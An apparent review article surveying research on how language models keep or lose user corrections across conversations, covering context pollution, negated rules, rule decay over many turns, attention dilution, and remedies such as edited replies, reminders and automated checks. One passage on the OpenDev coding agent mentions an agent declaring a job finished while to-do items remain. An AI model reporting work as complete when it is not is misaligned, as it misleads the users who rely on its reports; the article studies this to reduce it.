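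When the files contained no relevant examples, all four agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Sol, followed the same defaults in 359 of 360 runs. When all the existing files did the opposite, the agents followed the files in 359 of 360 runs. The agents had instructions to follow the existing code's conventions, which partly explains the result. But they had to infer those conventions from examples, and the examples overcame a very strong default.

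Zhu and colleagues then tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol would make two choices that contradicted every existing file. The agents made the desired choice in 59 of 60 runs when given a written rule and told that it took precedence over the existing code. They made it in only 38 when given a code sample showing that choice, and never when given neither.

In the test with identifiers, the rule opposed both the agents' default and all six existing files, much as a correction opposes both the training prior and the faulty replies. The agents followed the rule in 29 of 30 runs. The code sample worked every time for GPT-6 Sol and never for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Frontier models can therefore follow a clear rule despite several contrary examples, at least when the rule also states which source has priority. However, the agents hadn't written the contrary examples themselves, and they received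 the rule before starting work. Zhu and colleagues also didn't test the rule without the statement of priority.

### Replies with and without the earlier ones

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.2, on real conversations. The models answered users' messages with different versions of the conversation so far. One version was complete, while others replaced each earlier assistant reply with a one-sentence summary or a placeholder. GPT-5 judged the answers.

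Summaries often did as well as the full replies or better, and shortened the typical answer by about a quarter. Placeholders reduced quality modestly in the main test. Thirty-six per cent of later messages made sense on their own, but some requests depend on an earlier reply, such as a complaint that one of the model's references is wrong.

The team also looked for what they call *context pollution*, in which errors or habits from an earlier reply carry over into a later one. Claude Haiku 4.5 classified the answers, and the researchers checked some of its decisions. It labelled 104 of 729 answers from GPT-5.2 (14 per cent) as polluted. The most common type, with 39 cases, was *intent override*, in which the model repeats the content or style of an earlier reply although the user has asked for something else. In one conversation, a user asked Qwen3 4B to reflect on some code, and the model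 wrote another version instead.

The conversations contained 39 cases of intent override in 729 answers, or about 5 per cent. Many of the messages weren't corrections, so the failure rate for corrections could be considerably higher.

To test whether the earlier replies caused the problem, Huang and colleagues took 96 polluted answers from the three most common types and replaced all the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. When GPT-5.2 answered again, the classifier found no pollution. This rules out length as the main cause. But some of the improvement follows from the definition of pollution, since an error can't carry over from a reply that is no longer there. The team also doesn't report results from rerunning GPT-5.2 with the original replies, and some of the problems might have disappeared by chance.

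The earlier replies came from recorded conversations with older models, so GPT-5.2 hadn't written most of the text it carried over, but it seems to have treated this text as its own. In one of the tests with unrelated text, it apologised for the "garbage" in its earlier replies. In a separate test, the researchers gave models maths problems in pieces over several messages, which lowered their accuracy. Leaving the models' own earlier replies out of the conversation recovered part of that loss.

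Two other studies describe a similar tendency as inertia. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports that models' final answers resembled their previous replies equally closely whether the conversation so far had been good or bad. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026), agents in the same situation showed more inertia when the context contained a longer history of their actions. Keeping to an earlier reply is often useful, since users expect a revised itinerary to resemble the first one. Corrections are difficult because the model should keep most of the reply and change one feature.

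### Rules that name what they forbid

A correction can make the problem worse if it mentions what the user wants to avoid. People who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one, and some researchers have looked for the same effect in language models. If it exists, the instruction "don't use the word *delve*" could make a model more likely to use the word.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested this on Qwen2.5 7B with 2,500 prompts that each called for a one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Each prompt came once without a ban and once with an instruction not to use that word. The more likely the word was without the ban, the more often the model broke the ban:

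| Probability of the word without a ban | Answers that use it despite the ban (%) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 5 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 14 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 21 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 22 |
| 0.8 or higher | 44 |

A ban that names the word therefore usually works, though not reliably. The last row covers prompts where the model would have used the word at least 80 per cent of the time without the ban. The ban made the word more likely in 27 per cent of the prompts where it failed and 13 per cent of those where it succeeded, or about 410 of the 2,500 prompts in total. In 240 of those 410, the model's most likely answer still avoided the word. Most failures occurred because the ban lowered the word's probability too little or hardly changed it.

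The difference between failures and successes appeared in the last six of the model's 28 layers. Feed-forward layers pushed towards the forbidden word, and attention pushed weakly against it. When the ban failed, the feed-forward push was stronger and the attention push weaker. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not" in 90 per cent of the failures and 93 per cent of the successes, which rules out Rana's suspicion that this caused the failures.

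Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report a stronger effect. They put up to 1,024 tokens of other text after a ban on a word and found that, in most of nine open models, the word was more likely soon after the ban than after a long stretch of text. But any word is probably more likely soon after it appears, whether or not it was forbidden, so this comparison doesn't show that the ban made the word more likely than no ban would have. Several of the models, such as GPT-2, were also old and had no post-training, and the newer GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no effect.

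Forbidding an idea in a prompt still leaves traces of it inside the model. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect ideas in the internal vectors of Llama 3.1 8B. The classifiers detected a forbidden idea more easily than one the prompt didn't mention, even when the model's answer avoided it. At the last token of the prompt, the forbidden idea's signal was strongest in the early layers and then faded. When the prompt mentioned the idea without forbidding it, the signal stayed strong in the later layers. The ban therefore seems to weaken the signal before it reaches the output, rather than strengthen it.

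#### Positive and negative wordings of one rule

People often advise users to tell a model what to do instead of what not to do. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that models seemed to follow positive rules more easily when writing code, but it didn't compare two wordings of the same rule. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison by asking for answers of an exact length in several ways. The table shows the averages for 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

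| Wording of the rule | Answers with exactly N words (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5 |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0 |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9 |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1 |

Two of the negative wordings lowered performance by 9 or 10 points, and one lowered it by 20. The last two made no clear difference, although "Do not fail to" contains two negatives. When the rule allowed any length from 8 to 12 words, the "do not" wording also made no clear difference.

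Positive wordings could do nearly as badly as negative ones. In a second test with nine models, the first wording in the table succeeded 54.9 per cent of the time, a longer positive sentence 48.2 per cent, and one that put the number at the end 36.7 per cent. The worst "avoid" wording succeeded 33.8 per cent of the time. Length and word order therefore matter as well as negation, and a short, direct rule is a better aim than one that is merely positive.

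All of these rules name the number the user wants, so they test negative phrasing but not the effect of naming something forbidden. Rana recommends leaving out the forbidden word, for example by banning mention of any city instead of banning "Paris", but didn't test this. A broader ban may also exclude words the user would have accepted.

Naming an unwanted pattern in a correction is probably less likely to bring it back when the pattern is a matter of formatting. A ban on the word "delve" has to contain the word, but a user can write "no em dashes" or "no bullet points" without using either. The model's earlier replies still contain the dashes and bullets, though, and rewording the correction doesn't remove them.

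## How long a correction lasts in a conversation

A correction that works in the next reply may stop working five replies later, even though the user's message is still in the context. Measuring how often this happens requires conversations in which some rules stay in force while others change. Varshney and Yadav generated such conversations from scripts, so a program could check every reply.

### Rules that change over eight turns

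Each conversation has four to eight turns. The user begins with one or two rules, such as a word limit, a fixed closing phrase or an exact number of bullet points. Later messages add, change or withdraw rules, with up to three in force at a time. Half the conversations include a digression. The script records which rules are current and which the user has withdrawn, and a short test for each rule checks whether a reply follows it.

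Llama 3.1 8B followed fewer of the current rules at each turn:

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rules followed (%) | 89 | 84 | 80 | 77 | 74 | 71 | 68 | 65 |

Relapse showed no such trend. The model satisfied between 9 and 13 per cent of the withdrawn rules at every stage.

Factors other than length may also contribute to the decline. The number of current rules grows during a conversation, and only the longer conversations reach the eighth turn. The model missed 11 per cent of the rules at the first turn, so some later failures probably concern rules it never adopted. The 65 per cent figure therefore does not measure the share of corrections that last eight turns.

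#### Knowing the rules and obeying them

A model might make these errors because it loses track of which rules apply. To test this, Varshney and Yadav put a perfect list of the current rules before every user message. In a second version, the list also contained the withdrawn rules, marked "do not follow". They then tried two kinds of training. The table gives the results on 300 conversations, which included some types of rule that the training didn't cover.

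| Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Current rules followed | Withdrawn rules followed |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 80 | 13 |
| Perfect list of current rules | 88 | 15 |
| The same list, plus withdrawn rules marked "do not follow" | 87 | 38 |
| Trained to track the rules | 85 | 25 |
| Also trained on relapsed and correct replies | 83 | 9 |

The list of current rules improved persistence but did not reduce relapse. A withdrawn request for bullets, for example, was still in the conversation, and leaving it off the list did not cancel it. Naming the withdrawn rules nearly tripled relapse, possibly because the list repeated each one before every reply. This effect was stronger than most of the experiments with negative instructions found.

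The first kind of training taught the model to list current and withdrawn rules before answering. On familiar types of rule, the list was exactly right in 92 per cent of turns. But relapse on those rules rose from 11 to 26 per cent, so the model often wrote down that the user had withdrawn a rule and then followed it anyway. Varshney and Yadav had removed all relapsed replies from the training data, so the model saw many good replies but no relapses marked as wrong.

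The second kind of training supplied this information. It used 931 pairs of replies, with both replies in a pair answering the same message, and made the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. In most pairs, the worse reply followed a withdrawn rule. When the pairs only contrasted replies that broke current rules with replies that kept them, relapse rose to 28 per cent. When the labels in half the pairs were swapped, the training had almost no effect. The improvement therefore came from the contrast between relapsed and correct replies, not from additional practice.

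This training made the model worse at following other instructions, and its IFEval score fell from 72.5 to 66.0 per cent. Averaging the trained weights with the original ones recovered most of this loss, but the relapse rate then rose again to 15 per cent.

### One rule for fifty turns

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of conversation length. They extracted rules from real conversations, such as a ban on pronouns, and used them in simulated 50-turn conversations. They kept a rule only if models broke it at least 70 per cent of the time when nobody had mentioned it. Nearly all the rules should therefore go against a model's default behaviour, although the team measured the defaults of four small models and tested mostly larger ones.

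In the simplest case, the user gives one rule in the first message and never changes it. Across ten open-weight models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, accuracy fell by an average of 26 per cent between the first turn and the fiftieth. Gemini, the best of them, lost at most 12 per cent. Accuracy fell much further with more rules, by an average of 38 per cent when the user gave three rules at the start and 63 per cent when the user gave them one at a time.

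In another version, the user replaced the rule every five or ten turns. Accuracy returned to about its first-turn level after each replacement, even at turn 41. A model can therefore still take up a new rule late in a long conversation, but it has difficulty following one that the user stated many turns ago.

After a new rule replaced an earlier one, accuracy often fell faster than it had after the first rule. Canaverde and colleagues don't establish why. One possible reason is that replies written under earlier rules are still in the conversation and act as examples against the new one.

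A language model judged all these replies. It was right on about 94 per cent of test answers with known labels, and most of its mistakes were rejecting answers that did follow the rule. A more serious problem is that the software dropped older text when a conversation outgrew the tested model's context. The model may then have broken the rule because the rule was no longer in its context, rather than because it failed to use it.

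### Changes that the user considers and rejects

When a user proposes a change and then decides against it, the model should continue as before, but the rejected proposal stays in the context. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this with Intent-Eval, a set of 414 tasks in maths, programming, database queries and tool use.

In one task, a chef buys four bags of onions that weigh 50 pounds each and cost $1.50 a pound, so the answer is $300. The user reveals these details over several messages. After giving the number of bags, the user suggests changing it to two. In one version the user then rejects the change, so the answer is still $300, and in another the user accepts it, so the answer becomes $150. A neutral version contains two questions about the number of bags but no proposal. Chen and colleagues score only the final answer.

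The table shows five of the eight models. Their overall scores are calculated from the results for the four kinds of task.

| Correct answers (%) | Whole task in one message | Plain dialogue | With neutral questions | Change accepted | Change rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95 | 61 | 54 | 62 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93 | 63 | 61 | 60 | 54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96 | 56 | 55 | 50 | 54 |
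| Qwen3 8B | 87 | 49 | 46 | 44 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 34 | 32 | 26 | 24 |
| All eight models | 92 | 55 | 51 | 50 | 47 |

By far the largest loss, 36 points, comes from spreading the task over several messages, before the user proposes anything. Laban and colleagues found this effect in 2025. *Repair as Representational Work* (Sato, 2026) gives their average loss as 39 per cent over six kinds of task, and notes that models became much less reliable but lost little of their underlying ability. One likely cause is that a model replies before it has all the details and then builds on its early attempts. Huang, Choshen and colleagues recovered part of a similar loss by leaving out the model's earlier replies.

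The plain dialogue contains no correction, so this loss shouldn't count as a failure to keep to one. The neutral version is a better baseline for the effect of a proposed change, since it has the same number of messages. On average, scores were 1 point lower than in the neutral version after an accepted change and 4 points lower after a rejected one, but models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 5 did better with either kind of change than with neutral questions, while Qwen3 8B lost 15 points when the user rejected a change.

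#### Old and rejected values in the answers

Some errors clearly came from values that no longer applied. In one task, the model had to calculate the difference in earnings between two people who each completed 20 jobs, one at $0.80 a job and the other at $0.50. The user proposed raising the $0.80 rate to $0.90 and then rejected the idea. GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 anyway and answered $8 instead of $6. In another task, the user raised a car payment from 20 to 21 per cent of a salary, but Claude Sonnet 5 still used 20 per cent.

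Chen and colleagues looked for such values in answers that were right in the plain dialogue but wrong after a proposed change. Across ten models, after a rejected change, the rejected value appeared in 446 of 748 new errors (60 per cent). After an accepted change, the old value appeared in 201 of 649 (31 per cent). These counts include answers that only mention the value in an explanation, so they don't measure how often it caused the error.

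Some of the 748 new errors would probably have appeared without any proposal, because the models' answers also varied for other reasons. The models' total scores imply that about 345 answers were wrong in the plain dialogue but right after a rejected change.

This kind of confusion can occur even within a single message. When one message contained the whole task followed by a proposal and its rejection, accuracy was 84 per cent, compared with 92 per cent without the proposal. Repetition made the confusion worse. In four models, four rejected proposals lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points, while four rounds of neutral questions lowered it by 8.

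Further discussion lowered accuracy less after the user had made a decision. Four rounds of neutral questions lowered it by 3.5 points after the user accepted a change and by 2.7 after the user rejected one. An accepted change therefore doesn't seem to lose its effect faster than the other details of the task.

#### Training on the task as it finally stands

Chen and colleagues also developed a training method, Intent-OPSD, which uses two copies of the same model. The "student" reads the whole dialogue and writes an answer. The "teacher" reads one complete message that states the task as it stands after the user's decision. At each token of the student's answer, both copies compute probabilities for the next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, while the teacher's weights stay fixed. After training, the student answers from the dialogue alone.

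| Average accuracy of four models (%) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain dialogue | 46.1 | 59.4 |
| With neutral questions | 42.7 | 55.6 |
| Change accepted | 41.0 | 50.9 |
| Change rejected | 31.5 | 38.6 |

Accuracy rose in every version, but most in the plain dialogue, so the gap between the plain dialogue and the one with a rejected change grew from 15 to 21 points. The method evidently helped the models combine information from several messages more than it helped them ignore a proposal the user had rejected. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers did slightly better on rejected changes (39.1 per cent) and worse on everything else.

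### Attention shared among more text

Rules may fade because attention heads have to divide their attention among more and more tokens. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply in French. LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5, both common models at the time, drifted from their instructions within eight rounds.

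Li and colleagues measured how much of a smaller Llama model's attention went to the system prompt. The share stayed roughly constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. If attention had spread evenly over all the text, the share would have fallen steadily with every token. They acknowledge that the drop coincided with the drift but may not have caused it.

How quickly attention to a correction falls depends on how well it matches what a head is looking for. Suppose a head gives each of the P tokens in a correction a score that is m higher than the score of each of the t other tokens. Then the correction receives

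share of attention = P·eᵐ / (P·eᵐ + t)

For a correction of ten tokens, this gives:

| Other tokens in the context | Same score (m = 0) | m = 5 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 94% | 99.95% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 60% | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 13% | 96% |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 1.5% | 69% |

As a conversation grows, an attention head that doesn't distinguish the correction from other text soon gives it almost no attention, but a head that strongly favours the correction can still attend to it among 100,000 tokens. A model therefore doesn't have to lose the correction as the context gets longer. The risk is greater if the correction only weakly matches the head's query, or if other text, such as an older example of a date, matches it as well.

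#### The measured rate of fading

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how quickly a prompt loses influence on a model's internal vectors. The title refers to a result in physics, according to which a black hole retains only a few properties of the matter that formed it. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, each followed by the same text written by a person. Any difference between the internal vectors in the two runs must then come from the prompts. After t tokens, the size of this difference was roughly proportional to

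t^(−α)

In trained models, α was mostly between 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first layers. If α is 0.6, ten times as much text reduces the difference to a quarter, and a hundred times as much to about 6 per cent. The difference faded at the same rate whether the two sentences were unrelated or differed in one word.

Xiang also proved an upper limit on the difference for a transformer with L layers and a prompt of P tokens:

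difference after t tokens ≤ C·P·(L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

The division by t reflects the prompt's shrinking share of attention. The logarithm appears because later tokens can pick up information about the prompt and pass it on in the next layer, which slows the fading. The constant C depends on the model. The proof assumes that attention scores stay within fixed limits and that the vectors entering certain layers don't shrink to zero.

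This limit gives no information about texts of ordinary length. It becomes useful only when t is far larger than P·e^Δ, where Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest attention scores at a position. In the early layers of a trained model with 160 million parameters, Δ was typically about 17 or 18. For a prompt of 25 tokens, the text would have to be far longer than 600 million tokens (25 × e¹⁷), whereas Xiang's measurements stop at about 2,000. The rates of fading come from the measurements, not the theorem.

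An intervention provides better evidence that the division of attention matters. Xiang raised the prompt's attention scores just enough to offset how much its share would shrink if attention were spread evenly. In the last layer of the trained model, this lowered α from 0.65 to 0.25, so most of the fading disappeared. The change also made the model worse at predicting the text.

These measurements may exaggerate how quickly a correction would fade. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and no post-training. The text after the prompt came from unrelated Wikipedia articles, so attending to the prompt would have done little to help the models predict it. A rule about dates is also irrelevant to most of a reply, but it becomes highly relevant when the model reaches a date. Xiang averaged the vectors over 16 tokens at fixed distances, which could miss a strong influence at a few important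 positions.

### Rules that survive through the replies

A rule can keep working after its original statement has lost influence, because replies that obey it become examples for later ones. In another of Xiang's experiments, small models wrote freely after prompts that differed in a detail, wording, genre or language. After 512 tokens, a simple classifier could no longer tell from the recent text which detail, wording or genre the prompt had used. But it could still identify the prompt's language 81 per cent of the time for one model and 84 per cent for another, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

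When the text after the prompts was the same, the trace of the language in the internal vectors faded about as quickly as that of a single changed word. The language evidently lasted because the model's first words were in it and each later word continued the text before it. But with one model, between 4 and 11 of every 32 texts switched to another language.

Xiang also tested Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small post-trained model, with an instruction to answer only in French while the user wrote in English. Over eight turns, the French share of its replies fell from 90 per cent to between 81 and 87, and 78 per cent of the 32 conversations stayed in French throughout. Each English message favoured a switch to English, but the model's own French replies reinforced the instruction.

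The earlier calculation with dates shows how this could work. After a correction and three dates in the old format, the new format had a probability of 43 per cent. If the next date is in the new format, the odds in its favour triple and its probability rises to 69 per cent. If the next date is in the old format, that probability drops to 20 per cent. The first few dates after the correction can therefore determine whether the model keeps following the new rule.

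Once enough dates are in the new format, the model can keep using it even if the correction itself has no influence left. Ten new dates outweigh the prior of 1,000 to 1 and the three old dates combined by about 2 to 1 (3¹⁰ / (1,000 × 3³) ≈ 2.2). This assumes that every date counts equally, which probably overstates the effect of ten similar dates in the model's own replies.

Li and colleagues observed something similar, although in their experiment the effect worked against the model's own instruction. As two chatbots talked, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually adopted the other chatbot's instruction, which it could not see and could pick up only from the other's messages.

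If rules sustain themselves in this way, an average can be misleading. An accuracy of 75 per cent at the fiftieth turn could mean that every conversation breaks the rule a quarter of the time, or that three quarters of conversations keep it perfectly and the rest have lost it. Users would experience these very differently. A conversation can also recover after breaking a rule. In OpenAI's demonstration, GPT-5 broke the six-word rule and then followed it again in the next reply.

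A correction that rarely applies leaves the model few examples to follow in its earlier replies. Every reply can serve as an example of a rule about language or format, but a rule to ask before deleting files may not come up for an hour. When the model then has a file to delete, it has only the original instruction to guide it.

### Stronger models in short conversations

The largest losses so far come from small or older models. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, over 12 turns. The user states one lasting rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, then asks questions that invite longer answers. A reply succeeds only if it follows the rule and answers the question.

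The average success rate was 91 per cent at the third turn and 90 per cent at the twelfth, and most models' rates hardly changed. DeepSeek V4 Flash never failed, while Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded only 62 per cent of the time and accounted for about 47 of the 79 failures. Gemini's success rate fell by 10 points between the third turn and the twelfth, but with 25 replies at each stage, that is only two or three replies. GPT-5.4 judged the replies, although it was also one of the models tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly agreed with its verdicts on a sample of 200.

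Zhu and Yuan also asked each model to state the rule, in a separate copy of the conversation so that the question couldn't affect the scored reply. In 89 per cent of the failures, the model could state the rule, so it was still available to the model. Varshney and Yadav's trained model could similarly list the rules that it went on to break. But a question about the rule directs the model's attention to it in a way that an ordinary request doesn't, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model took the rule into account when writing the scored reply.

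Sato found no losses at all in a small test of Claude Sonnet 5 and ChatGPT 5.5 in July 2026. The test had four steps:

1. The user asks for a small program for a shopping cart.
2. The user tells the model to store all amounts of money as whole numbers of cents.
3. The user asks for an unrelated function that finds the three most expensive items.
4. The user asks to see the whole program.

Of the 20 trials, 15 gave a clear result, and the model kept the rule in all 15, including seven in which it rewrote the whole program at the third step. Sato wanted to test a common complaint that models lose corrections when they rewrite a file. In ten further trials, the third message asked the model to restructure the program. The model adopted the rule in eight of these and kept it in all eight.

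So few trials can't rule out occasional losses. If a model lost the rule with probability p, it would keep it in all 15 independent trials with probability (1 − p)^15. This is 5 per cent when p is 18 per cent, so the true loss rate could be nearly that high. For the eight restructuring trials, the corresponding limit is 31 per cent. Models more often failed to adopt the rule than lost it later. They didn't adopt it in three of the 28 trials with complete records.

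#### Why the results differ

Part of the difference probably comes from the strength of the models. Varshney and Yadav cite a study of programming conversations in which a model with 8 billion parameters followed withdrawn rules 1 per cent of the time at first and 40 per cent as rules accumulated. Stronger models in that study seldom followed withdrawn rules. But general ability isn't a reliable guide, since Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse in Zhu and Yuan's test than GPT-5.4 mini, which succeeded 98 per cent of the time.

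The opposition between a rule and a model's default doesn't seem to explain Sato's result. Only one of the 20 programs stored money in whole cents before the user asked for it, so the rule did require a change. But the corrected program stayed in the conversation as an example of the rule, and the model could continue from it. When a user bans a phrase the model often uses, the earlier text is a weaker reminder, because a paragraph without the phrase doesn't show that it is banned.

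The tests also differ in length and complexity. Sato's final check came two turns after the rule, in a program of 40 to 100 lines. Sato also collected public accounts by people who had built software with AI tools, some of whom reported losing corrections in projects with many files, after tens or hundreds of turns. One person noticed a dropped rule about currency only because fractional amounts began to appear. Losses that don't show in the finished product are easier to miss, so these accounts can't establish how common lost corrections are.

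Tests of stronger models in longer conversations are therefore especially useful. In additional trials of up to 50 turns, Zhu and Yuan found that models again broke rules they could state. Canaverde and colleagues included Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in their 50-turn tests. It did better than the open-weight models, but its performance still declined. Neither study's conversations closely resemble a coding session in which an agent reads files and runs commands for hours.

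A stable result over 12 turns is weak evidence about much longer sessions. Suppose a model has a 0.5 per cent chance at each turn of losing a rule for good. Between the third and twelfth turns, it would lose about 4 per cent of its rules, a change too small to detect reliably with Zhu and Yuan's 175 replies at each stage. Over 200 turns, it would lose 63 per cent.

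## Ways to make a correction hold

In an ordinary chat, a user corrects the model by adding a message after the faulty reply. Users and developers can also change the faulty reply itself, repeat the correction when it applies, check the model's work against it, or store it somewhere that remains available after the conversation ends.

### Editing the faulty reply

If an earlier reply pulls a model back to its old pattern, one remedy is to edit that reply. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested a method in which the user corrects the wrong passage directly in the model's text, deletes whatever depended on it, and has the model continue from there. The paper compared this with ordinary feedback, which the user sends as a new message and the model responds to with a complete new answer. Software played the user in these tests.

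Some of the tasks were logic puzzles in which the model fills in a grid, so the team could follow every cell from one reply to the next. They measured

feedback acceptance = named cells that the next reply corrects / wrong cells named in the feedback

correction through reasoning = unnamed cells that the next reply corrects / wrong cells not named in the feedback

Suppose eight cells are wrong and the feedback names four of them. If the next reply corrects three of those four and one of the other four, acceptance is 75 per cent and correction through reasoning is 25 per cent.

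With ordinary feedback, three small models kept more than 90 per cent of their correct cells from one reply to the next, but acceptance and correction through reasoning both generally fell over ten turns. Acceptance dropped most between the fifth and ninth turns, although it stayed high for Qwen2.5 7B. Correction through reasoning ended below 10 per cent. Some of this decline may be unrelated to the conversation, since the cells still wrong after several rounds are probably the hardest. But when the team removed everything except the puzzle, the latest reply and the latest feedback, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B corrected more unnamed cells in later turns, though they also lost more correct ones. The older replies evidently helped the models keep correct cells but made it harder for them to revise wrong ones.

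Editing the reply raised the rate of correction through reasoning at every turn and the rate of acceptance in later turns. The method itself accounts for part of the rise in acceptance, because the editor has already written the right value and the model only has to leave it unchanged.

A further test, shown in the middle column of the table, separated the effect of the edit from the effect of how the model receives it. The model got the edited reply in a new message, with the whole conversation still in its context.

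| Problems solved by the last turn (%) | Ordinary feedback | Edited reply in a new message | Model continues the edited reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths, Qwen2.5 7B | 86 | 86 | 93 |
| Competition maths, Gemma 3 4B | 83 | 85 | 88 |
| Science questions, Qwen2.5 7B | 46 | 61 | 69 |
| Science questions, Gemma 3 4B | 27 | 52 | 53 |

For Gemma on science questions, nearly all the improvement came from the edit, which GPT-5-mini wrote using feedback based on the correct answer. For Qwen on maths, all the improvement came from continuing the edited text. The gain from continuing the edited text is better evidence that old errors in the context do harm, because both conditions used the same editor.

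Fifteen people who had written scientific papers also tried the method on summaries by Gemma 3 27B. They rated it above ordinary feedback on all five questions, most clearly on fatigue, and gave the highest ratings to being able to choose freely between the two. Several found ordinary messages better when they knew what they wanted but not how to word it.

Choi and colleagues didn't test conventions, but the calculation with dates suggests that editing could help with them too. If the user rewrites the three old dates in the first itinerary, they become evidence for the new format, and its probability rises from 43 to 99.8 per cent (odds of 20 × 3³ to 1). The main obstacle is that most commercial providers don't let users make a model continue from edited text. A user can still paste a corrected version into the next message, which resembles the middle column of the table.

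### Repeating the rule when it applies

A rule stated at the start of a session may be far from where it applies. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes this problem in OpenDev, an open-source coding agent. Its instructions might include running the tests after every edit. The agent does so for the first few turns but stops after 20 tool calls, even though the instruction is still in the context.

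Bui's solution is software that detects when the agent is likely to go wrong and inserts a short reminder just before its next step. For example, if the agent is about to declare a job finished while items remain on its to-do list, the software adds a message listing them. It has eight detectors, which also check for problems like repeated reading without action or a failed tool call that the agent hasn't retried.

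OpenDev adds reminders to the conversation as if the user had written them. Bui reports that early versions marked as system messages were noticeably less effective, and suggests that the model treated those as background. Specific advice such as "read the file again" worked better than telling the agent to try again. Reminders that appeared at every step made the agent loop on the reminder itself, so OpenDev now shows most of them one to three times.

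This is a builder's report and gives no compliance rates, so it can't show how much each choice contributed. Controlled studies support only parts of it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compared a short reminder to stay in an assigned character with repeating the full character description. Repeating the description did slightly better overall, but the advantage was no longer statistically significant when strongly and moderately expressed characters were analyzed separately. The short reminder helped only with strongly expressed characters. If conventions behave the same way, "write dates as day-month-year" is a safer reminder than "remember my formatting rules".

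One reminder may not be enough to make a correction hold. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a model had to keep a running count while irrelevant text arrived before every message. Fifteen of 20 runs went wrong, and each of these got one reminder stating the correct count. Eight recovered for at least five steps, but four of those later failed again. With so few runs, the true share that fails again could be from 16 to 84 per cent. A reminder of a date rule might last longer, because the rule stays the same while a count changes at every step.

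Reminders take up some of the context, and somebody has to decide when to send them. The timing is easy for a rule about deleting files, because the software can detect the command and send the reminder then. It is harder for a ban on a phrase the model often uses, because the ban could apply to any sentence.

### Checking the work against the rule

A reminder makes the rule available at the right time, but the model may still not follow it. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference the *access–compliance gap*. An agent has access to a correction that is in its context or that it can retrieve from memory. It complies if its final reply or files follow the correction.

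To measure the gap, they collected 32 long transcripts from one person's work with coding agents and found 142 cases in which an agent had violated a correction. From these they made 19 new tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent had removed its temporary files. The task itself never mentioned the rule. Six models did the tasks under five conditions:

| What the agent had | Checks passed (%) |
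|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6 |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5 |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0 |
| All the rules | 55.0 |
| Relevant rules with explicit conditions, checked as the agent worked | 70.1 |

Even with every rule in its context, an agent failed 45 per cent of the checks. Removing the irrelevant rules didn't help, so the agents weren't simply distracted by too many rules. In some failures, the agent acknowledged the correction or repeated it in its plan but didn't follow it. The models Zhu and Yuan tested also broke rules they could state.

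Mem0's lower score is harder to interpret because it retrieved at most five memories for each task, so the agent may have failed some tasks because it never saw the right one. The last experimental condition also changed two things at once, adding checks as well as explicit conditions to the rules. The tasks came from one user's recurring complaints, so they probably contain more rules that agents tend to break than a typical set of corrections would.

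#### How the checks work

TellOnce turns each correction into a rule and, where possible, a test. The test specifies when the rule applies, what evidence is needed, and what counts as a violation. A program can check a few simple kinds of rule, such as a word limit, and a language model judges most of the others. Before using a test, the system tries it on three to nine invented cases, and a separate model call has to label them the same way. If the test fails this trial, the agent still receives the rule as advice.

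Suppose a user says, "In this project, preserve comments explaining why a workaround is needed," and the agent later edits a file with such a comment. A checker compares the file before and after, and sends the edit back for revision if the workaround remains but its explanation is gone. If the checker has no record of the earlier text, it returns "unknown" rather than a pass. Checks can also block an action before it happens or send back a reply before the user sees it. The agent gets at most three revision requests per user message.

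#### Results on new tasks

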